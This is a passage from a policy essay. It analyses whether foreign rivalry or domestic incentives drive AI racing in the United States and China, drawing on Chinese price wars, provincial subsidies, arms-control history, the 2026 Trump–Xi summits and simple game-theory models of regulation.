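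Critics of the race claim have mostly attacked one version of it, that the Chinese state is racing to build AI far beyond human ability and use it to gain lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, compared the American claims with public evidence of Chinese policy and concluded that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage and, citing Snyder, suggests that some American advocates believe the story while others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

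Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this in April 2026 with a paper on technology companies as power brokers. They traced the claim through newspaper advertisements, industry papers, hearings and policy submissions, and recorded what each speaker wanted. The Transformer article by one of the co-authors sets out much of the evidence. The method is good at showing who made the claim and when, but weaker at showing what officials would have done if nobody had made it.

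Critics have relevant funding ties too. The article names the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as one of the groups that seem to have shaped President Biden's China policy, and discloses that the foundation is Transformer's main funder.

The evidence against a state-led race is fairly strong. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a national AGI project would need. Chinese developers also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known, raised around $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the race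 to AGI is among American companies.

This evidence is limited because, as Abiri points out, Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and rule changes. A government would be unlikely to announce a secret project, although a computing effort on the American scale would be hard to hide. The position may also be changing. In its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, China says it will explore ways to develop general AI, and the heads of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI.

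### The case that the threat is real

Chinese companies can threaten the American lead without a national AGI project. By a measure Abiri cites, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in the thirteen months to early 2025. Amodei now puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that anyone can win a decisive advantage but expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

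Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told senior party officials to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI might change how countries fight wars, and he accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony. That year, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, partly to help the industry grow. Abiri sees this as a Chinese version of the American habit of giving up safety rules for speed.

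Kot argues that outsiders cannot easily tell civilian AI from military AI, which makes the AI+ Initiative less reassuring. China could build models and data centres for its factories and later use them for its army. American planners have already used a commercial model to choose targets in Iran, and they would be careless to assume that Chinese officers will not do the same.

Many people who warn about China probably believe what they say. Some of the officials behind Biden's chip controls had no product to sell. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford before serving on the Schmidt commission and then working in the White House. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company that mentioned China only to make money would probably have kept those customers.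 Snyder's theory does not settle whether such people are sincere, because it allows for people who sincerely believe something that is also in their interest.

The claim also comes from outside industry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a 2025 literature review, found that the idea of an AI cold war came largely from state actors and policy commentators who saw AI as central to national security.

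Abiri takes a different line from most critics, because he accepts that China is a rival and asks whether deregulation would help to beat it. He argues that it would help only if three things were true:

- A lead gained by moving fast would last.
- Safety rules would slow companies down substantially.
- The security gained from speed would outweigh the security lost by dropping safeguards.

He thinks all three are false. He argues that AI methods spread within months, and that well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty for companies, as environmental standards pushed carmakers towards better technology. He adds that weaker safeguards would make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons, which would endanger Americans no matter who led the race.

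His argument about short leads is strong against the claim that a brief burst of speed would secure lasting dominance. But a country whose lead disappears within a year may feel it has to keep racing just to avoid falling behind. The argument would also fail if AI research sped up enough for a small lead to grow by itself. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh considers this possible at some point. The evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic makes it more plausible than when Abiri wrote.

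### Real, exaggerated, and decisive

A foreign threat can be real and still be exaggerated, and whether it caused a given policy is a separate question that has to be judged for each policy. The threat from China is real, because Chinese companies are serious competitors and AI has obvious military uses. On the public evidence, though, the claim that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence is exaggerated.

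Biden's chip controls are the best evidence that the foreign threat is a cause of AI racing. The administration announced them in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They cost American chip makers sales, so the administration put its fear of China ahead of Nvidia's interests. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so commercial interests, or the belief that exports would keep China dependent on American chips, had become more influential. Officials who thought they were in a close race for superintelligence would have been unlikely to let their rival buy the chips.

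In the repeal of Biden's AI safety order, the foreign threat served mainly as a justification. The Republican Party promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, six months before DeepSeek released its R1 model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, and Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to do so.

Legislators of both parties agreed that the United States must beat China, yet 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws that its supporters called necessary for beating China. The House and Senate votes on the ban show that belief in the threat doesn't by itself determine which policy a legislator chooses, so groups with different interests can all appeal to it.

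An exaggerated claim about a foreign threat can become more accurate over time. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, Americans who warned of a race with China will have better evidence for it.

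## Competition among companies and local governments inside China

China is a good test of the domestic-incentives explanation because its politics differ so much from America's. The Communist Party faces no competitive elections, and no super PAC can punish a legislator for supporting AI rules. Yet *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among some 5,100 Chinese AI firms, driven as much by the market as by the state. If American campaign money and stock markets were the main sources of AI racing, Chinese companies should be under much less pressure than this.

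### Price cuts and frequent releases

In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 per cent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Another round of price cuts began in May 2026. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports most of the cuts below, and Lin gives the size of DeepSeek's cut.

| Company | Model | Price change, May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 | down 99% |
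| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | down 75%, announced as permanent |
| Tencent | Hy-MT2-Pro | down nearly 70% |
| MiniMax | M3 series | down 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 50% off in a midyear sale |

Companies sometimes raise prices, as DeepSeek did for its latest flagship models in August. In May, a UBS analyst quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Token Pricing Defies Price War Fears* said that demand for AI had outgrown the supply of computing power, which gives companies less reason to discount.

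Chinese AI companies compete by releasing models quickly in response to one another, as well as by cutting prices. Price cuts alone wouldn't amount to AI racing, since a company could sell an old model cheaply and take its time over the next one. In July 2025 the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2, which was unusually good at coding, and the columnist Thorbecke notes that Alibaba updated its Qwen model within about a week to improve on the same skills. In mid-November 2026 Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu and Alibaba all released models within about a week of one another. Alibaba said that its Qwen4-Max beat both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), so it evidently cared about its Chinese rival as well as the American one.

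New companies are also still entering the field. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares the newest entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build their own large models.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and adapt them. This is a cheap way for a company with few foreign customers to become known. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on China, describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen by March. Open weights also help competitors catch up, so a developer's lead doesn't last long and it soon needs another release. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max to itself, which suggests that companies publish weights as a business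 tactic and stop when they think they can charge for a model.

### Staff, money and chips

China's leading AI developers all work within a two-hour flight of one another, and Lin describes ByteDance and Tencent recruiting researchers from rivals with offers worth millions. Investors there tolerate losses as readily as American investors do. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) on revenue of 724 million yuan, yet by April its shares had risen more than 570 per cent from their listing price (Fortune (2026)). In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with support from Tencent, which also builds competing models, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng (2026)).

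Foreign rivalry has its clearest effect in chips. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that American export controls pushed Chinese policymakers to make self-sufficiency in chips their first priority. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent. Alibaba is now training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (Global Times, 2026). Without the American controls, Chinese developers would probably still buy mostly from Nvidia and would compete with one another just as hard.

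### Cities that bid for AI companies

Local governments carry out much of China's industrial policy. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, provincial and city officials advance by delivering visible results in industries that Beijing has prioritized before their time in the post ends. Because officials compete with each other for promotion, one gains little from a new data centre if the neighbouring province opens two. Scholars disagree about how much results affect promotion. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that leaders of provinces with faster economic growth were more likely to be promoted, but Victor Shih and two colleagues found in 2012 that connections to senior leaders affected promotion and growth did not.

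Local spending gives officials a second motive. Provinces are usually expected to contribute their own money alongside the national AI fund, which is worth 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and officials who have committed local money need visible results to justify the spending.

The most distinctive subsidy is the compute voucher, with which a city pays part of a company's bill for renting chips. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), the city is setting aside 600 million yuan for vouchers that cover up to 30 per cent of the rent, 300 million to help firms pay to use other companies' models, and 100 million to help them buy training data. Other cities commonly pay between 30 and 60 per cent of the rent. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek,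 has offered as much as $1.1 million.

Suppose a start-up has 10 million yuan to spend on chips. With a 30 per cent voucher it can rent 10/0.7 ≈ 14.3 million yuan of computing, and with a 60 per cent voucher it can rent 10/0.4 = 25 million. A city that doubles its rate therefore offers the start-up 75 per cent more computing, a good reason to move there. But the total funding is small. At 30 per cent, Shanghai's 600 million yuan would support about 2 billion yuan ($280 million) of rent, less than Anthropic spends on compute in three days. Vouchers help start-ups survive and keep many companies competing, but they do not pay for the largest models.

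Local rivalry also appears in official documents. Lin reports that officials in Anhui province cited regional competition, not national security, as the reason for their AI investments. Anhui's plan is weak evidence about other provinces, but People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 uses of "artificial intelligence" in the 31 provincial five-year plans, an average of about 45 per plan.

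Some of the spending was wasteful. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without checking whether the local grid could support them. An investigation by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), found that some localities kept going through workarounds, either having private firms build the centres or telling state-owned companies to buy the servers.

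Provinces compete for different things. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with cheap hydroelectric power, has no leading AI developer and concentrates on data centres, in line with the planning commission's 2022 scheme to send computing work inland. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou has about a quarter of the AI capacity of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis.

### Involution

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution" (*neijuan*), meaning that everyone works harder or charges less and nobody ends up better off. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the English word in 1963 to describe Javanese rice farming, which absorbed more and more labour without producing more food per person. The Party's Politburo warned companies against such competition in July 2024.

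A year later President Xi Jinping complained that local governments always chose AI, computing power and electric vehicles for new projects, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (Bloomberg Law, *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke*, 2025). Three months earlier, he had urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). An ambitious local official could reasonably pay more attention to the earlier message than to the later complaint.

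Regulators have stepped in repeatedly, without much success. On 13 February 2026 the market regulator summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's video app Douyin and three other platforms and warned them against cutthroat competition (Caixin Global, *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition*, 2026). Over the Lunar New Year holiday that followed, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance gave away billions of yuan to attract users to their AI apps (Caixin Global, *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War*, 2026). The price cuts in the table came three months later. In September the planning commission and the market regulator published a method for deciding when a price is illegally low, but *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (Yu, 2026) describes it as a rule for manufacturers.

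Food delivery is a rough test of whether Chinese technology companies race without a foreign rival. JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me face no American competitor in this market, yet they spent heavily to take customers from one another. The regulator summoned them in May 2025 over problems in the business, called them back in July to ask for rational competition, and in September was still watching for excessive subsidies. Alibaba, which owns Ele.me, also took part in the AI price war. This is good evidence that Chinese technology companies need no foreign threat to compete ruinously on price, but weaker evidence about whether they would also rush to build more capable models.

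Ending involution might speed up AI development. According to ProMarket, Beijing hopes companies will spend the savings on research and development. In May, a draft commentary for *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal, told the platforms to stop their price wars and invest more in AI and cloud computing (The Next Web's *China just told its tech giants to stop fighting on price*). Officials object to involution because it wastes money and pushes prices down across the economy, so they have no reason to oppose competition that produces better models.

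### Agencies with different jobs

Four Chinese agencies matter most here:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, guides investment and tries to coordinate the provinces.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes industry. It helps oversee the national AI fund, and its plan for manufacturing calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls online content and registers chatbots before they open to the public.
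- The State Administration for Market Regulation polices prices and monopolies.

These jobs can conflict, even within one agency. The planning commission encouraged compute vouchers in December 2023, and cities then used them to outbid one another. In August 2025 a commission official, Zhang Kailin, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and asked provinces not to duplicate one another's work (Fortune, 2025).

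China's rules for generative AI may reflect bargaining among agencies. The internet regulator alone issued a strict draft in April 2023. Seven agencies, including the planning commission and the industry ministry, issued a milder final version in July. It exempted models that a company does not offer to the public, and it asked developers to improve the accuracy of their training data, whereas the draft had required them to guarantee it. The agencies responsible for growth may have won these concessions. But companies had also objected to the draft, and the Politburo had called for more attention to general AI between the two versions, so Krasner's point about presidents may apply to Xi as well. Another possible explanation, from Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), is that policy moves between control and growth as leaders' confidence in China's technology and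 economy rises and falls.

Evidence about Chinese agencies is much weaker than evidence about companies and cities, which advertise their prices and subsidies. Outsiders can rarely do more than compare drafts and see which agencies signed. Historians know what General LeMay wanted because the American government published the memos, but any Chinese equivalents are secret.

### How the two countries compare

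Chinese and American developers share the same basic commercial incentives, since customers can switch, researchers can leave, and investors reward growth. Fixed computing costs probably put less pressure on Chinese developers. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

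Local governments push harder for AI projects in China than in the United States because Chinese officials answer to superiors who asked for such projects, whereas American voters can reject a data centre, as they did in November. But more than 30 American states offer tax breaks to data centres, so American Affairs goes too far in saying that the bidding between Chinese provinces has no American equivalent.

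China's central government also has more power over companies than Washington does. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, and Chinese companies could hardly take it to court as Anthropic did in the United States. So Beijing could probably slow its developers more easily than Washington could, if it wanted to, though its failure to stop the price wars casts some doubt on this.

Chan says that the Chinese AI industry as a whole concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and uses such as robots, although a few developers also talk about AGI. Scarce chips explain much of the emphasis on efficiency. Efficiency also helps developers build more capable models, because one that halves the computing needed to train a model can use the savings to train a second model or a better one. Competition over efficiency therefore also advances the most capable models, though more slowly than competition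 among companies with American-sized budgets would.

### Two contests without a quarrel between governments

If the US and Chinese governments trusted each other completely, the reaction term in Richardson's equation would disappear for both countries. Domestic pressure to race would remain, because Alibaba would still have to respond to Moonshot, and OpenAI to Anthropic.

The two contests also affect each other through the market, without either government's involvement. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI cut the prices of two models by 80 and 20 per cent and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise. The American companies were also competing with each other, so Chinese models may be only part of the reason. But a price war that began between ByteDance and Alibaba can now reduce the revenue OpenAI uses to pay for its data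 centres.

Each contest also makes trust harder. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Party-controlled Global Times, argued that the real motive was market dominance. Its reporters pointed to Anthropic's computing contracts and planned stock listing, and quoted analysts who expected safety rules to burden newcomers more than leaders. Anthropic's six-week delay two months later is some evidence against the article's argument. But a Chinese official deciding whether to believe an American offer to slow down would find the same contracts in Anthropic's own filing.

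## What agreements between states leave unsolved at home

Many proposals for slowing AI racing start with the US and Chinese governments. Supporters of these proposals treat each country as a single racer, as in Allison's unitary-actor model, so they expect the whole country to stop once its government is willing to. But if companies and agencies create much of the pressure to race, a willing government still has to stop them.

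### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence between states. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each state would foresee this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, and to allow inspections that can distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

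Hendrycks and colleagues also describe several "AI Manhattan Projects" that corporations are already paying for. A threat that stops a government may not stop these corporations. Suppose that sabotage would cost each of five American companies $100 billion, and that any company that speeds up raises the chance of sabotage by 4 percentage points. Speeding up then costs that company $4 billion on average, and costs the five together $20 billion. If the company expects to earn an extra $10 billion by speeding up, it will do so, even though the industry as a whole loses. The government would count the full $20 billion and want the company to hold back, but it would need legal authority to require this, which a foreign threat does not create.

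Secret sabotage deters companies even less. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which makes sabotage easier to hide, but a company that mistakes an attack for bad luck has no reason to be more careful. It would probably train the model again, and meanwhile some of its customers would switch to another American company.

*Against racing to AGI* accepts that this kind of deterrence would slow both sides, but only while cyberattacks work. If AI projects became very hard to hack, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Companies have good reasons of their own to become hard to hack, and Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to improve its security. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, but they think either might if the other's AI were visibly improving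 itself very quickly.

### Verified limits on compute

A treaty could limit how much compute each country uses to train models, and inspectors could check compliance. Its supporters assume that each government would accept a limit if it could be sure the others were complying. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armies want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would continue in secret.

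In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think verification is hopeless. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This objection is stronger against limits on what models may do than against limits on compute, because large data centres are hard to hide.

Even if both countries kept to a limit on compute, their companies could race in other ways. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, while better methods make each unit of compute go three times as far. The combined effect grows twelvefold a year. If a treaty froze compute, the effect would still grow threefold. Measured in doublings, that is

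log 3 / log 12 ≈ 44 per cent

of the old pace. Companies would also move money and staff from buying chips to improving methods. If that raised the yearly gain from methods to fourfold, the pace would recover to 56 per cent. A limit on compute would therefore slow development a great deal without ending the race. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so a limit may only buy time.

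Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to obey a treaty because American institutions enforce treaties at home, but they expect Chinese companies to ignore it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms agreements. Their argument is a reason to distrust Beijing, but it also implies that a treaty would restrain American companies, a point many other critics of treaties overlook.

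### One project instead of many

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan-style programme, which would concentrate the American effort in one government project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would easily spot it, that a large fraction of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait quietly for it to succeed.

An international project would be less threatening. It would resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. Dodge and Hochberg warn that sharing can also spread a technology. They say some of the material and training countries received under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme ended up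 in weapons projects.

Both versions would reduce domestic racing if the project actually replaced the companies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with four American companies, one Chinese company, an enmity of 1 and everyone's capability known, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent. Merging the four American companies leaves two teams and lowers the probability to 42 per cent, with enmity unchanged. Keeping all five companies and halving the enmity lowers it to 45 per cent, so in this model a domestic merger reduces the risk about as much as a large improvement in relations.

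A government would find it hard to replace the AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American output. The same share today would be about $125 billion, less than a fifth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. A project of that size would add another competitor for chips and researchers. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI outright would cost about $2.75 trillion at their November valuations. Government projects can also split into competing laboratories, as the nuclear weapons programme did with Los Alamos and Livermore.

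### A lead protected by export controls

Export controls are meant to keep China behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would also give the United States room to slow down and make its AI safe at the critical moment. He assumed that the country has a single lead and that somebody can decide to use it up by slowing down.

In practice, several companies are close to the lead. If export controls lengthen the American lead over China from 9 months to 18, but the best American company stays two months ahead of the next, that company can still pause for only two months before it loses first place. The remaining months are useful only if all the American companies pause together, and export controls do not coordinate such a pause.

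Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible rather than use its lead for a pause. They also want strict controls on chips, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled staff, which they think could preserve that lead for up to ten years. They admit that enforcement has been poor, citing, for example, a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

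Export controls that seem to fail can lead to more controls. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe how American rules led Nvidia to design weaker chips for China, and how DeepSeek did well with them. American officials took DeepSeek's success as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. Liu and Widder show well how each side interpreted that success, but they give less evidence on whether the controls slowed Chinese developers.

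### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. He defined a country's win-set as the set of agreements that would win enough support at home. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

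Suppose the two presidents are negotiating a limit on how fast each country's compute may grow. China, which has fewer advanced chips, will accept any limit up to 60 per cent a year. The American president would sign at 50, but the Senate will approve nothing below 80. No limit is acceptable to both China and the Senate, so there is no treaty, although both presidents want one. The American president could then win votes by exempting military data centres, as the Pentagon and its contractors want. If that brings the Senate down to 60, the treaty passes, but with a large gap in what it covers.

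Putnam distinguished cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader signs in good faith and then cannot deliver. The distinction matters for AI because the two look much the same from abroad. If American companies broke a limit that Washington lacked the power to enforce, Chinese officials would probably conclude that Washington had never meant to honour it. Beijing has the same problem, since Chinese cities kept building data centres after Xi complained about them.

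### What arms control has cost at home

American presidents have paid for most of the major nuclear agreements with promises at home.

| Agreement | Promise at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Four safeguards, including an active programme of underground tests | 80–19 |
| SALT I, 1972 | A new missile submarine ($942 million requested for fiscal 1973) and a new bomber ($445 million) | 88–2 |
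| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, signed 1996 | About $4.5 billion a year for ten years to maintain warheads without testing | 48–51 in 1999, rejected |
| New START, 2010 | About $85 billion over ten years for warheads and the plants and laboratories behind them | 71–26 |

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. In return for their support, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted vigorous underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the air, and better means of detecting Soviet cheating. Kennedy agreed, but General LeMay still told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already committed to it.

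The United States carried out about 300 nuclear tests up to the end of 1962 and more than 700 from 1963 to 1992, nearly all of them underground. The 1963 test ban treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but it was a weak limit on new weapons from the start because it allowed underground tests, and the safeguards ensured that the laboratories would carry them out.

The 1972 SALT I agreements with Moscow allowed both the submarine and the bomber that Laird demanded in return for them. The freeze on missile launchers did not cover bombers, and it let new submarines replace older launchers. The freeze was already loose because it did not count warheads, and the bargain weakened it further. Such promises do not always last, though. President Carter cancelled the bomber in 1977, and it entered service only because Reagan revived it four years later.

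Before the Senate voted on the 1996 test ban, the laboratories had already received the programme Clinton promised them. Their directors told senators that it looked useful but that it would take years to show whether it worked. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed, and the laboratories kept the programme. Many of the senators who voted against the treaty doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and funding the laboratories could not resolve that doubt.

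The same promise made the treaty harder for some other countries to accept. India refused to sign, objecting in part that countries with advanced laboratories could go on improving their weapons without explosions. The treaty cannot enter into force without India.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican who bargained hardest over the treaty, won a promise of another $4.1 billion over five years for nuclear modernization. He voted against the treaty anyway, though 13 other Republicans voted for it. The extra money was about 5 per cent of the modernization total, and Obama's officials had planned much of the rest anyway because the weapons and factories were old. The bargain left the warhead limit intact, but the treaty expired in February 2026, while the Sentinel missile and the other new weapons will be in service for decades.

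AI companies would probably also want something in return for supporting a limit, such as the energy and permits they asked the White House for in 2025. If a president won their support by approving more data centres, the companies would have much more capacity ready when the limit ended.

### Summits, a hotline and new models

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, so the year is an early test of whether better relations affect companies. Their May meeting in Beijing continued a thaw. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States eased some controls on AI chips such as Nvidia's H200, and China suspended export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November.

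In September Xi visited the White House, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

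Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the agreement has nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

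Some tensions remained. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. At the meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). On 30 November, the Trump administration warned American companies that recent actions by the Chinese government had made doing business in China riskier (PBS News, *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China*, 2026).

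Companies did not visibly respond to the diplomacy. American and Chinese companies kept releasing new models in November. OpenAI and Anthropic held some work back in the autumn, but neither gave better relations with China as a reason.

This fits the domestic-incentives explanation but is weak evidence for it. If foreign rivalry drives the race, companies and governments would slow down only if they had less to fear from the other country, and a hotline alongside tighter chip rules gave them little reason to be less afraid. Companies had also planned their autumn releases before the September summit. A limit on compute or training would be a much better test because it would change what each side expected the other to build.

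Putnam's theory explains the choice of topics rather well. A hotline and a promise about military decisions place no burden on AI companies, so no powerful group at home had a reason to resist them. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails, and these measures did not require him to add any.

### What only governments can do

Defenders of agreements between states argue, with good reason, that a government can bind every company in its territory, including the most reckless, whereas a company can restrain only itself. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a single state's borders. Governments are therefore best equipped to control the domestic part of the race, and a treaty could give them a reason to do so.

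A treaty can also end a programme that contractors and an armed service want to continue. In 1969 Nixon planned as many as 12 missile-defence sites. After the 1972 treaty limited such sites, the United States finished only one, in North Dakota, and the programme cost about $6 billion. In October 1975, a day after the site became fully operational, the House voted to shut it down. The system's poor performance also helped its opponents, but the treaty had already ruled out the other sites.

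The other advantage is political. Opponents of domestic limits argue that restraint helps China, and that argument would lose most of its force if Beijing accepted the same limit. Suppose that, whatever China did, 30 senators would support a limit on AI development and 35 would oppose it, while the other 35 would support it only if China accepted one too. An American limit alone would get 30 votes. A joint limit would get 65, which is two short of the 67 a treaty needs when all senators vote, but enough for an ordinary law. Nixon used the easier route for SALT I's freeze on launchers, which both houses of Congress approved by joint resolution.

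The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably the closest precedent for a treaty that covers private companies, because it lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The main American chemical trade association supported it, partly because countries that stayed out would face restrictions on trade in chemicals. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, but companies had no duty to admit inspectors until Congress passed a separate law in October 1998. That law weakened the agreement by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barring inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until 2000, three years after the Senate's vote. The leading AI companies release several new models a year, so a similar delay could leave many models uninspected.

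## Rules that act on the race between companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention applied to American factories only after Congress passed a law to implement it. Congress can regulate American AI companies without a treaty, by changing what each company gains from developing AI quickly.

### A penalty in the two-company game

In the earlier example, two AI companies can each be careful or fast. Each earns 6 if both are careful and 4 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 2. Suppose the government fines each fast company 3.

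| | Second company careful | Second company fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First company careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **First company fast** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the second company is careful, the first earns 6 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If the second is fast, the first earns 2 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Being careful is now the best choice in both cases, so each company earns 6 instead of 4, and neither pays the fine.

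Without the fine, going fast is worth 2 more than being careful, whatever the other company does. If regulators catch a fast company with probability p, a fine of F therefore works when

pF > 2

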